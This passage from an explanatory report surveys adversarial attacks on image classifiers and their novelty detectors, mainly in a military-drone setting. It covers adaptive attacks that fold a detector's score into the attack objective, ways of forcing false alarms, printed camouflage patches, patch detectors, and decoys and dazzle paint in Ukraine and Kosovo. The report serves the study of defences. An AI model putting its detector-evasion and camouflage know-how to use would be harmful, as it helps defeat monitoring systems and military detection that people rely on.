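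The most robust detector used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. It ran the classifier 30 times on each image and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and 75% of the altered digits from an attack not designed to evade it. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this to the uncertainty term in the attack's objective. The detector computed uncertainty from softmax shares, whose slopes vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight on that term worked throughout the attack. They replaced the term with the average classifier loss over several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. An image that fools all these copies gets consistent answers and therefore a low uncertainty. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed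 changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

Weak attacks had also made several detectors look better than they were. One detector, which read the classifier's intermediate layers, caught 99% of images made by two simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that still wasn't designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. They recommend testing any new detector against a strong iterative attack whose objective covers both the classifier and the detector.

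### Starting from an unfamiliar image

Carlini and Wagner altered familiar images, whereas Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, started from unfamiliar ones, using photographs of other kinds of object and images of pure random noise. They altered each image so that the classifier would assign it to a class the attacker had chosen. This is closer to the case of an opponent who wants a harvester or a weapon carrier to pass as an ordinary truck.

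One of the tested detectors was ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017. ODIN divides the raw scores by a constant and slightly adjusts the image, then applies a threshold to the largest softmax probability. The other detector used a classifier trained to assign equal probability to every class for synthetic unfamiliar images. Both detectors treat high confidence as a sign of familiarity, so an attack that produces a confident answer evades them without a separate term for the detector in its objective.

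Sehwag and colleagues found that the detectors, which had caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images, missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones. The attack's success varied with the detector and the starting images. On CIFAR-10 networks, the attack moved 81.6% of one set of internet photographs into the attacker's chosen class against ODIN. Against the specially trained classifier, it did so for 47.1% of another set of photographs.

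The starting image also mattered for a classifier trained to resist small changes to familiar images. Attacks made it output the attacker's chosen class 22.9% of the time when they started from familiar images and 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise. The training had covered only images close to familiar ones, but an attacker can start from any image. A classifier that resists altered images of familiar objects, such as trucks, may therefore not resist altered images of unfamiliar ones, such as harvesters.

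### Feature distance and combined scores in 2026

Detectors have improved since 2019, and many now use feature distances instead of softmax probabilities. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* tested whether this helps against an adaptive attacker. The study changed CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8% at the largest change. The classifier still gave the original label with almost full confidence.

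With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, softmax and energy detectors flagged none of these images. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. The study then added the Mahalanobis distance, d, to the attack:

minimise L(x′) + λ · d(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ at least a set amount

L is again the loss for the correct class, which this attacker wants to keep low.

| Weight λ | Images that kept the label | Images the detector flagged |
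|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

The attack evaded the detector over a twentyfold range of weights with almost no trade-off. The altered images stayed the same distance from the originals throughout that range. The attack also reduced detection to zero on a network trained to resist small perturbations.

Adding a second feature detector, on an earlier layer of the network, helped only until the attack targeted it too. When the attack targeted only the detector on the last feature layer, the earlier one still caught 22% of the images. When the attack penalised both detectors' distances, neither caught any. A nearest-neighbour detector that compared only the directions of the feature vectors caught none even when the attack targeted only the last-layer detector.

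One version, which fitted a separate covariance matrix to each class, at first seemed immune because it flagged every image at every weight. However, the study had set its threshold on the same images used to fit the detector, and its false alarm rate was 77% on familiar images not used for fitting. With a properly calibrated threshold, this version also caught none of the adaptive attack's images.

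*TriScore* combines three signals in the expectation that they will be harder to satisfy together than individually. The signals are an energy score, an estimate of how close the image is to changing class, and a measure of how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or cropped. The detector gives the most weight to whichever signal is most unusual for that image. The testers attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs on each of four networks, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 4 brightness steps. They scaled the classifier's and detector's gradients to the same length before combining them, so that λ alone set the balance.

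At the best weight, which was 0.25 or 0.5 depending on the network, the attack reached the 86% to 99% success rates mentioned earlier. It also fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The same altered images evaded five other detectors, which the attack had not targeted, at least 99% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate, so an operator who switched from TriScore to the energy or softmax score after such an attack would gain almost nothing.

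The images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* are unrecognisable to people, so an operator who looked at one would know something was wrong. TriScore's attacked photographs, however, look normal, so even an operator watching the drone's video would be unlikely to notice the attack.

### A detector that seemed to force a choice

Kalita and Singh reached a more favourable result with a detector that measures how stable the classifier's output is under mild changes to the image. It rotates the image by two degrees, brightens it, raises its contrast, adds noise, blurs it and compresses it. It then scores the image by how often the label stays the same and how little the confidence changes. An adversarial image often lies in a small region that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, and a slight blur can move it out of that region.

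The attack used 20 steps of PGD against four CIFAR-10 networks. Its objective rewarded a wrong label and penalised instability under the six changes. The AUROC here measures how well the detector separates attacked images from clean ones.

| Budget (brightness steps) | Weight λ | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 4 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
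| 8 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 8 | 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 8 | 5 | 9% | 5% |

At a weight of 5, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but the classifier mislabeled few of them. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker using this objective can fool the classifier or keep the image looking stable, but rarely both.

The results at a weight of 1 make "rarely" doubtful. The study does not report how many images achieved both aims at a fixed threshold, but its averages imply a minimum. At a false alarm rate of 5%, any attacked image that sets off the alarm must look more suspicious than at least 95% of clean images, so a detector that catches a share c of the attacked images has an AUROC of at least 0.95c. With a budget of 8 steps the AUROC was 67%, so c was at most about 71%, and at least 29% of the attacked images went undetected. Only 14% of the attacks failed to change the label, so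 at least 15% of the attacked images had a wrong label and raised no alarm. The true share could be much higher. With a budget of 4 steps, the same calculation gives no useful minimum.

The study also left the most promising attacks untested. It tried only three weights, none between 1 and 5, and pursued both aims from the first step. Its penalty favours stability for whatever label the image currently has, so a high weight makes the correct label more stable until the label changes, just as the attack in the one-dimensional example moved back to the nearest familiar truck. An attacker could change the label first and then stabilise the wrong one, or average the classifier's loss over all six altered versions of the image. Carlini and Wagner made a similar change by averaging over copies of a network, and their attack on the dropout detector went from mostly failing to working 98% of the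 time.

Kalita and Singh acknowledge that stronger attacks may break the trade-off, and they don't claim robustness. Their detector may well make attacks harder, as dropout did, but the evidence doesn't show that an attacker has to choose between the two aims.

### Forcing an alarm

To force an alarm, an attacker only has to maximise S(x + δ) within the budget. The classifier's output doesn't matter, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight for a second objective. This makes forcing an alarm easier than carrying out an attack that must also change the label.

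*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* produced forced alarms unintentionally. At its smallest setting, the attack moved each image by a Euclidean distance of at least 1. A distance of 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is less than 5 brightness steps per value. People recognised 88% of these images, about the same as for unaltered ones, though this figure is based on only 16 answers. The classifier labelled all of the images correctly, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged every one. In a system with a fallback, each of those alarms would have been unnecessary.

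Detectors that check whether the label stays the same under mild changes to the image have a similar weakness. Kalita and Singh prove that a change to the image can flip the label only if the gap between the two highest raw scores is at most √2 times the distance the change moves the raw scores. An attacker can therefore edit a truck image until its "truck" score is barely above its "bus" score. The classifier still labels the image correctly, but a slight blur may now flip the label and trigger the alarm.

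Pooling evidence over several frames gives little protection against an attacker who can edit all of them. Under the multiplication rule described earlier, with b at 0.5, three successive frames with p-values of 1% would push M past an alarm level of 100. The attacker can evade the same rule by keeping each p-value at or above 25%.

An attacker may be able to do this without seeing inside the system. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content moderation service this way. They estimated how small changes to an image affected the service's output by submitting slightly different images and comparing the results, then made it classify harmless pictures as objectionable with high confidence. The service is a classifier, not a novelty detector, but the effect resembles a forced alarm because a filter meant to stop bad inputs blocks good ones. An attacker has fewer chances to test images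 on a drone in flight, unless they have captured one or can buy the same model.

### Whether to flag a slightly altered familiar image

Researchers disagree about whether a novelty detector should flag a photograph of a familiar truck that someone has altered by a few brightness steps. Some consider the image unfamiliar because it comes from an attacker rather than the source of the training data. *TriScore* follows this view and counts attacked ImageNet photographs as inputs to flag. Others hold that the picture still shows a truck, so the detector should accept it and the classifier should label it correctly. Some training methods, discussed later, teach detectors to keep accepting such images.

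Existing detectors treat these images very differently, so they don't settle the question. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* compared two detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, on photographs of house numbers and on ordinary adversarial examples. The adversarial examples were made from CIFAR-10 images with a PGD attack that did not target the detectors.

| Input | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by softmax |
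|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered familiar images | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 70% | 53% |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged altered familiar images more reliably than images of things the classifier had never learned, while the softmax detector did the opposite. A benchmark that labels altered familiar images as unfamiliar would therefore strongly favour the Mahalanobis detector, but one that labels them as familiar would count almost all of its alarms as false.

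For a system with a fallback, whether the detector should flag altered images depends on how much harm each error does. Let F be the harm from an unnecessary fallback, such as a drone abandoning its patrol, and H the harm from acting on a wrong label. Let q be the share of images on which an attacker can change the label within the budget. If the detector flags every altered image, each attack does harm F, even when the classifier would have been right. If it accepts them all, each attack does harm qH on average. Flagging does less harm when q is greater than F/H.

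The hardened CIFAR-10 network in the same study labelled 45% of images correctly under a standard attack, so q was about 55%. If a wrong label does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary return home, accepting altered images causes an average harm of 5.5F per attack and flagging them causes F, so the detector should flag them. If a better classifier brought q down to 5%, accepting them would cause only 0.5F. The choice also depends on the fallback, because F is much higher for a taxiing aircraft that stops on an active runway than for a drone that flies home from an empty road.

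This comparison overstates the case for flagging altered images, because it assumes that the detector catches them. An adaptive attacker can evade many of the detectors that react to small changes. With such a detector, the attacker can either leave the altered image's score above the threshold to force a fallback or push it below to get a wrong label accepted. Accepting altered images at least removes this easy way to trigger the fallback, but only if the score stays below the threshold for every change within the perturbation budget.

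A third option is to raise the alarm only when the classifier's label is wrong, whether or not anyone has altered the image. The fallback needs this information, but the monitor doesn't have the correct label, so it must estimate whether the classifier is wrong. Kalita and Singh tested their stability score for this purpose on attacked images. Its AUROC for ranking wrong labels as more suspicious than correct ones was 79% to 87% at every weight they tried, compared with 6% to 50% for the softmax score. On clean images, the stability score was slightly worse than softmax at finding errors, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

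## Printed patches and computed camouflage against perception and its monitors

An attacker who can't edit a drone's images can still lay a printed pattern on a truck's roof. Printing alters the pattern's colours, and the view and light change as the drone moves, so attackers design each pattern to work from many views. Such patterns can hide people, road signs and vehicles from neural networks, but few tests appear to have included a novelty detector.

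Most physical tests target an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that isn't there.

### Designing a pattern for many views

In simplified form, an attacker who wants to hide an object looks for the pattern p that minimises

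average over views v of C(v, p) + a · N(p) + b · V(p)

C(v, p) is the object detector's confidence that the object is present when pattern p appears in view v. Software simulates the views by rotating, shrinking, brightening and blurring the pattern and pasting it into photographs. N(p) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. V(p) penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur away. The weights a and b set how much these penalties count. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for road signs that includes the printing penalty. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for patches on people that includes the smoothness penalty.

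The table shows why the average matters, using invented confidences for a truck carrying one of two patterns. The object detector reports the truck if its confidence is at least 50%.

| View | Pattern designed for the first view | Pattern designed for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Near, from the front | 2% | 30% |
| Far, from the front | 70% | 45% |
| Near, from the side | 85% | 40% |
| Far, from the side | 95% | 65% |
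| Average | 63% | 45% |

The first pattern hides the truck almost completely in one view but fails in the other three. The second is much weaker in that view but hides the truck in three of the four.

A patch optimised over many views can still fail when it is damaged or folded. *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that damage to one small segment can disable the whole pattern, because the parts of a patch often depend on one another. It reduced this dependence by erasing random segments during optimisation. *DAP* (2023) simulated the folds in clothing for a patch on a T-shirt. Its success rate was 82% on digital images and 65% in physical tests, but the two tests used different object detectors, so printing may not explain the whole difference. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that patches combined with natural image noise degraded networks further, so poor images don't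 always help the defender.

### Area and plausibility

An attacker using a printed patch is limited by how much of the scene it covers and how odd it may look, rather than by a budget of 8 brightness steps, since a patch can turn a white surface black. In the earlier example, an attacker shifted the novelty score by 48 points by changing each of an image's 30,000 values by 8 steps. A patch covering 5% of the image controls only 1,500 values, so by the same arithmetic it would have to change each by 160 steps to get the same shift. A patch covering 20% would need 40 steps. These estimates are rough because the slopes of a real score don't stay constant over such large changes.

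Early patches were blotches of bright colour that people noticed at once. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* replaced them with images from a generative adversarial network, a program trained to produce realistic pictures. The attacker searches only among pictures this program can make, so the resulting "naturalistic" patch might look like a dog or a flower. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) reports a survey in which 40 people rated its patches as more natural, on average, than earlier ones.

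We can't predict how a novelty detector will score a patch from how unusual the patch looks to a person. People find a dog printed on a shirt unremarkable because they know that shirts often have pictures on them. A novelty detector trained on photographs of vehicles may give a high score to a truck with a picture of a dog on its roof. A blotchy patch that people notice immediately may barely change the score if it covers few pixels.

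Some drones also carry a thermal camera, which records the heat that surfaces give off. Ordinary ink changes that heat very little, so a printed pattern that fools the colour camera may hardly show up in the thermal image. To fool both cameras with one patch, an attacker would need materials that alter the heat pattern as well as the colours. The two patterns would have to share the same area, and each would restrict the design of the other.

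### Tests on roads and pedestrians

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed a patch 24 cm square for volunteers to wear. Their method attacks the object detector's confidence, the position of its boxes and the step that removes duplicate boxes, because otherwise one stage can compensate for errors in another. They tested the patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, from straight ahead and from 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials per combination. It worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. With only 20 trials per combination, even 20 independent successes would be consistent with a true success rate of 86%.

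These distances are very short for a drone or a car. A patch 24 cm wide at 1.5 metres looks as large to the camera as one 4.8 metres wide at 30 metres. A patch that size might fit along the side of a truck, but it is too large to wear.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, wanted a patch that would also work on networks the attacker had never seen. They optimised it against two object detectors and tested it on those and a third. They measured the results by average precision, which is 100% if a detector finds every object and makes no false detections. A predicted box normally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least about half of the total area the two boxes cover.

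On a standard dataset of everyday photographs, the third object detector's average precision was 57% with a plain grey patch and 32% with the adversarial one. The grey patch is a control, because any patch that covers part of an object makes it harder to recognise. The team also put printed patches on vehicles and people outdoors and indoors. It published pictures of missed objects and described the success rates as high but gave no figures, so the physical test shows only that the attack can work.

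Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, built a patch whose effect depends on its surroundings. The network recognises a stop sign carrying the patch until someone shines coloured light on it or puts a traffic cone nearby. One colour makes the network miss the sign, and another makes it report a traffic light. An inspector who drives past to check that a car's network recognises the sign may therefore find nothing wrong.

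The team printed the patch as a 50 cm square and drove a ground robot towards it from 15 metres away at 18 km/h. They counted an attack as successful only if the network read the sign correctly without the light and made the intended errors with it.

| Object detector | Success on digital images | Success with the printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86% | 46% |
| YOLOv5 | 72% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN | 80% | 37% |

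Jiang and colleagues suggest that the lamp's colours differed from the simulated ones and that they had little control over its brightness. Hiding the sign still worked 96% to 99% of the time, while changing its label worked 59% to 69% of the time. The cone was less reliable, and its success rate against the YOLOv5 object detector fell from 96% within 5 cm of the sign to 52% at 15 to 20 cm.

While the robot was moving, the light hid the sign from the object detector in 75% to 88% of frames, depending on the distance and the detector. The robot's camera took 30 frames a second, so it recorded about 72 frames between 15 and 3 metres from the sign. If the attack worked in 80% of them, the detector would still find the sign in about 14. A car that brakes after one detection would stop, but one that requires detections in ten successive frames might not.

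Chen and colleagues re-evaluated attacks and defences on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system sold for ordinary cars. They added patches to recorded video, so their results don't include the effects of printing. OpenPilot estimates the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise.

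Every defence tested had a serious drawback. Randomly resizing and padding the images reduced the 34-metre error to 5 metres, but under the same attack it caused an average error of 21 metres for cars 60 to 80 metres away. Repairing the images with a generative model also reduced the error to 5 metres, but took one to two seconds per image. In separate tests on stop signs, random noise did more damage than the attack that had worked best against distance estimation. This suggests that the attack wasn't well suited to stop signs, so these tests are weak evidence about that network's robustness.

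The usual measures can also exaggerate the danger. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that a patch may shrink the box around a pedestrian to the upper body. Average precision then counts the person as missed, although a car would still brake. They count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person has no box touching them. In one test of an older patch on an unfamiliar object detector, the conventional success rate was 52% and theirs was 36%. But their measure isn't always lower, because one missing person is enough for the whole image to count as a success.

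An attacker may not know which network the target uses. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes how the box labelled "person" disappeared when a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert was held up in front of a camera. Weckert designed the pattern against the public YOLO software. He could not say whether it would work on the Berlin police cameras that prompted the project, because the police have not disclosed their software.

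### Vehicles seen from above

Vehicle camouflage has to work from every side, so attackers usually design it on a three-dimensional model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the first method of this kind. The attacker trains a second network to predict how strongly the object detector would respond to a simulated vehicle with a given paint scheme, then uses this network's gradients to search for the scheme with the lowest predicted response.

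Physical tests often use scale models. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) stuck printed patterns on a 1:24 scale model car and took 100 photographs of each pattern from three distances in three settings. Its pattern reduced the average precision of Faster R-CNN to 53%. *CNCA* (2024) printed more natural-looking designs for 1:12 scale models. These tests cover the printing and the viewing angles, but not haze, dirt or the few pixels a real truck occupies in a high-altitude image.

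In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence proposed laying patches on aircraft and ships too large for camouflage nets. They reported that a patch covering a small part of such an object could prevent its detection in drone images. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted textures worked very well, but that textures someone could realistically apply to a vehicle worked less well. Combining a practical texture with changes to the vehicle's shape made up most of the difference.

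*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested 24 patches on buses, cars, trucks and vans, the same four classes as in the earlier drone example. The patches could fool object detectors, but they were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. An opponent who used them might conceal a truck but make it clear that something was being hidden. Newer designs try to avoid this. *VFACamou* (2026), a wearable camouflage against drones, matches its colours to the surroundings to deceive human observers as well as networks.

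### Programs that look for patches

Patch detectors search an image for adversarial patches. Most erase any patch they find and run the object detector again, but in a system with a fallback they could raise an alarm instead. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) combined a fast search for known patch signatures with a slower analysis of the scene's meaning that can find new kinds of patch.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for naturalistic patches. During training, the detector learns to focus on the features that make a patch effective as an attack. On new images, it suppresses the features that make the patch look natural. Wu and colleagues reported that it improved average precision on these patches by 60% on average over earlier methods.

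Zheng and colleagues later tested NAPGuard and ten other defences on 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. NAPGuard raised the average precision for detecting people from 31% without a defence to 76%, about the same as the best defence. Results varied greatly between attacks. The last column gives the overlap between the area NAPGuard marked and the true patch, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Patch | Appearance | Finding people, no defence | Finding people, with NAPGuard | Overlap |
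|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | conspicuous | 34% | 74% | 65% |
| T-SEA | conspicuous | 37% | 79% | 77% |
| DM-NAP | naturalistic | 71% | 74% | 35% |
| GNAP | naturalistic | 73% | 81% | 11% |

The naturalistic patches did much less damage but were much harder to locate, so an attacker has to give up some strength for a natural appearance. *DynamicPAE* (2024) reported a similar trade-off with patches whose strength the attacker can adjust. NAPGuard detected the patches at their strongest setting with an average precision of 95%, compared with 66% for an older naturalistic patch. Adjusting the patches for stealth weakened the attack.

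Zheng and colleagues concluded that naturalistic patches are hard to find because they are varied, and therefore less like the patches a defence has learned from. Conspicuous patches resemble one another more. Researchers had often attributed the difficulty to fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds. If their explanation is right, patch detectors have an out-of-distribution problem, much like the novelty detectors that Lee and Kang tuned on known outliers. Retraining NAPGuard on more varied patches raised the average precision for finding people from 71% to 86% on DM-NAP, and from 52% to 73% on a type of patch left out of the training data.

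Two of the defences, NutNet (from Lin and colleagues) and DIFFender, come closer to novelty detectors because they use generative models to find regions that don't fit the distribution of clean images. NutNet gave the best overall protection in the benchmark, with an average precision of 77% compared with DIFFender's 56%, and was among the faster defences.

For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels. Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well here too. One exception was PAD, which often misidentified people as patches and erased them. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

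The printed patches targeted only the object detectors. In a separate test, the team designed adaptive attacks with full knowledge of each defence, and these attacks substantially bypassed many of the defences. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a complex model that is hard to optimise against, and DIFFender benefited from its randomness. The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked had a similar advantage until they found a better objective, so a stronger attack might still defeat PAD or DIFFender. Zmask and Jedi have a better reason to resist adaptive attacks, because they look for properties that patches need to work, and removing those properties also weakens the attack. However, both gave less protection than NAPGuard against ordinary patches.

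### Novelty detectors and printed patterns

The recent tests differ in which defences they ran and whether the attacker designed the pattern to evade them.

| Study | Test material | Defence running | Pattern designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | patches worn by people | none | no |
| Zhu and colleagues | patches on vehicles and people | none | no |
| Jiang and colleagues | patch on a stop sign | none in the road test | no |
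| Chen and colleagues | patches added to recorded video | image cleaning and retraining | no |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 printed patches | patch defences | not in the printed test |

None of these studies ran a general novelty detector that could hand control to a fallback. Their success rates therefore measure only how often the attacks fooled the perception network, as with the digital attacks that put zero weight on the detector. They don't show how many of the patches a novelty detector would have flagged.

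Hiding attacks can defeat novelty detectors that score only the objects already found in an image. If a patch stops the drone's object detector from drawing a box around a truck, the novelty detector has nothing to score and can't raise an alarm. Scoring the whole image avoids this, but a small patch may have little effect on the score. The patch may not even be on the truck. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) showed that a single patch elsewhere in the scene could suppress almost every detection in the image.

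The digital results give good reason to expect that attackers could also evade a novelty detector with printed patterns. If the detector's score has usable gradients, an attacker can add it to the objective that is averaged over views, just as the digital attacks added it to the classifier's loss. No known principle makes a feature distance resist this. The lack of a published attack on a novelty detector is therefore not enough reason to rely on it to stop printed patterns.

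The digital success rates don't apply to printed patterns, because those attacks could adjust every pixel of one particular image, while a printed pattern controls only part of the scene and has to keep working as the camera moves. For SwitchPatch, moving from digital images to print cut success by between about a third and just over a half, even without a novelty detector to evade. Pooling evidence over frames may also help more against printed patterns than against digital edits, which an attacker can adjust in each frame. The attacker can't correct a printed pattern when a change of angle raises the novelty score for several frames in a row.

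Here too, forcing an alarm is probably easier than evading the novelty detector. The attacker doesn't have to keep the pattern inconspicuous, and may not need to know anything about the novelty detector except that it reacts to unusual scenes. A large sheet with a strange pattern might be enough. The printed tests didn't measure this, because a patch that leaves the object detector's output unchanged counts as a failed attack.

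To measure both risks, testers would have to fix the alarm threshold in advance, then run the complete system against some patterns printed to evade the detector and others printed to trigger it. They should count results per drone pass as well as per frame, because triggering the fallback once can end the patrol, and one correct sighting may be enough to find the truck.

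## Decoys and dazzle paint in war

Armies have simpler methods of misleading an observer than the printed patterns in the last section, which take a computer search against a neural network to design. Two of these methods have opposite effects on a novelty detector. A decoy imitates a familiar target, so the detector doesn't flag a good copy. Dazzle paint covers a real target in bold, contrasting shapes that make it look unfamiliar. The detector may correctly flag the target as unfamiliar, but this still helps the opponent because the system then holds back from acting on it.

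In the earlier table of ten vehicles, an ordinary truck had a novelty score of 31 and the alarm threshold was 50. A plywood copy of that truck might score 30, and a real truck painted with stripes might score 70. Any threshold low enough to flag the copy would also flag the ordinary truck. A threshold high enough to accept the striped truck would also accept the horse-drawn cart, which scored 55.

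Russia has tried both methods on its own bases. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on bare concrete to attract missiles, and that in 2023 it laid tyres across the wings of real aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

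### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia sends large numbers of decoys with its Shahed attack drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves and reflects them to their source. The lens gives a small, light drone a radar echo strong enough for air defences to treat it as an armed Shahed.

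The decoys' share of Russian launches has fallen somewhat. Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, describes an interview in which Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, put it at half. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* gives his figure as 40% by that October. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, counted 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, about 37% of them not Shaheds but mostly Gerberas. The share also varies from night to night. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, found that it usually rises in mass attacks and can drop to 20% in small, targeted ones.

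Anokhin's monthly counts also give a rough idea of how much of Ukraine's effort goes to decoys. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, 3,065 of them strike drones and 2,066 decoys. Ukraine intercepted 4,245. Even if it stopped every strike drone, 1,180 of those interceptions were of decoys. Anokhin lists the remaining 886 drones as hits. If those were all strike drones, Ukraine intercepted every decoy, and decoys made up almost half of its interceptions.

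We can't tell from these counts how many missiles the defenders wasted on decoys, because Ukrainian totals can include drones they jammed without firing a missile. And because some decoys carry explosives, as Ihnat pointed out, an air defence crew that correctly identifies a Gerbera may still have good reason to shoot it down.

The cost of shooting down a decoy depends on the weapon the defenders use. Maurin estimates that a decoy costs less than $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $500,000 missile would cost at least 50 times as much as the decoy it destroyed. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so using one against a $10,000 decoy could cost Russia more than Ukraine.

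All this evidence concerns radar. The reflector produces a real, strong echo, and the mistake is concluding that it came from an armed drone. The launch figures don't show how often a Gerbera would fool a neural network that classifies camera images, because such a network uses different information.

Maurin, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company called Fog Defence, argues in an essay that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. The essay's example of success is a deception of people, in which a fake radio call drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker and a Ukrainian drone saw them. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because Maurin has a commercial reason to claim more.

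Maurin also expects a new decoy to work best when the other side first meets it. Once that side has confirmed examples, it can train a classifier to label that type as fake, but only if the sensor can pick up some difference between the decoy and the real target. The decoy's maker can remove such differences one by one, but each improvement raises the price, and a decoy has little advantage once it costs as much as the target it imitates.

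### Damage assessments after Kosovo

NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows how hard it is to measure what decoys achieve, even after the fighting ends. Yugoslav forces made dummy artillery from logs and old truck wheels. They also protected a bridge by making a fake one nearby from plastic sheeting stretched across the river, which NATO aircraft bombed repeatedly.

NATO sent a team to inspect the sites after the war, and its commander, General Wesley Clark, presented the results in September 1999. The following May, Newsweek published much lower figures from an unreleased US Air Force report.

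| Target | Wartime claims, as given by Newsweek | Successful strikes, NATO assessment | Verified destroyed, Air Force report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | about 450 | 389 | 20 |

The last two columns measure different things. NATO counted successful strikes, including those that did not destroy the vehicle, based on wreckage and other evidence such as cockpit video and witness reports. The Air Force figures cover only what investigators could verify as destroyed, and Yugoslav forces had time to tow damaged vehicles away.

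Decoys account for an unknown part of the gap between the hits pilots claimed in Kosovo and the wrecks found. Pilots may also have missed, or two may have claimed the same tank. The people choosing targets were often looking from above 15,000 feet, so Kosovo is evidence that cheap decoys can deceive trained observers at a distance, but it doesn't show how a neural network would have done with the same view.

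### The striped trucks of 2026

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted with bold stripes began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

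Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Its drones included the Hornet, an American polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator picks a target, which software may have pointed out, and the drone then completes the attack by itself. The stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet's guidance, according to a Russian blogger quoted in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana.

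Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, likewise says that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data.

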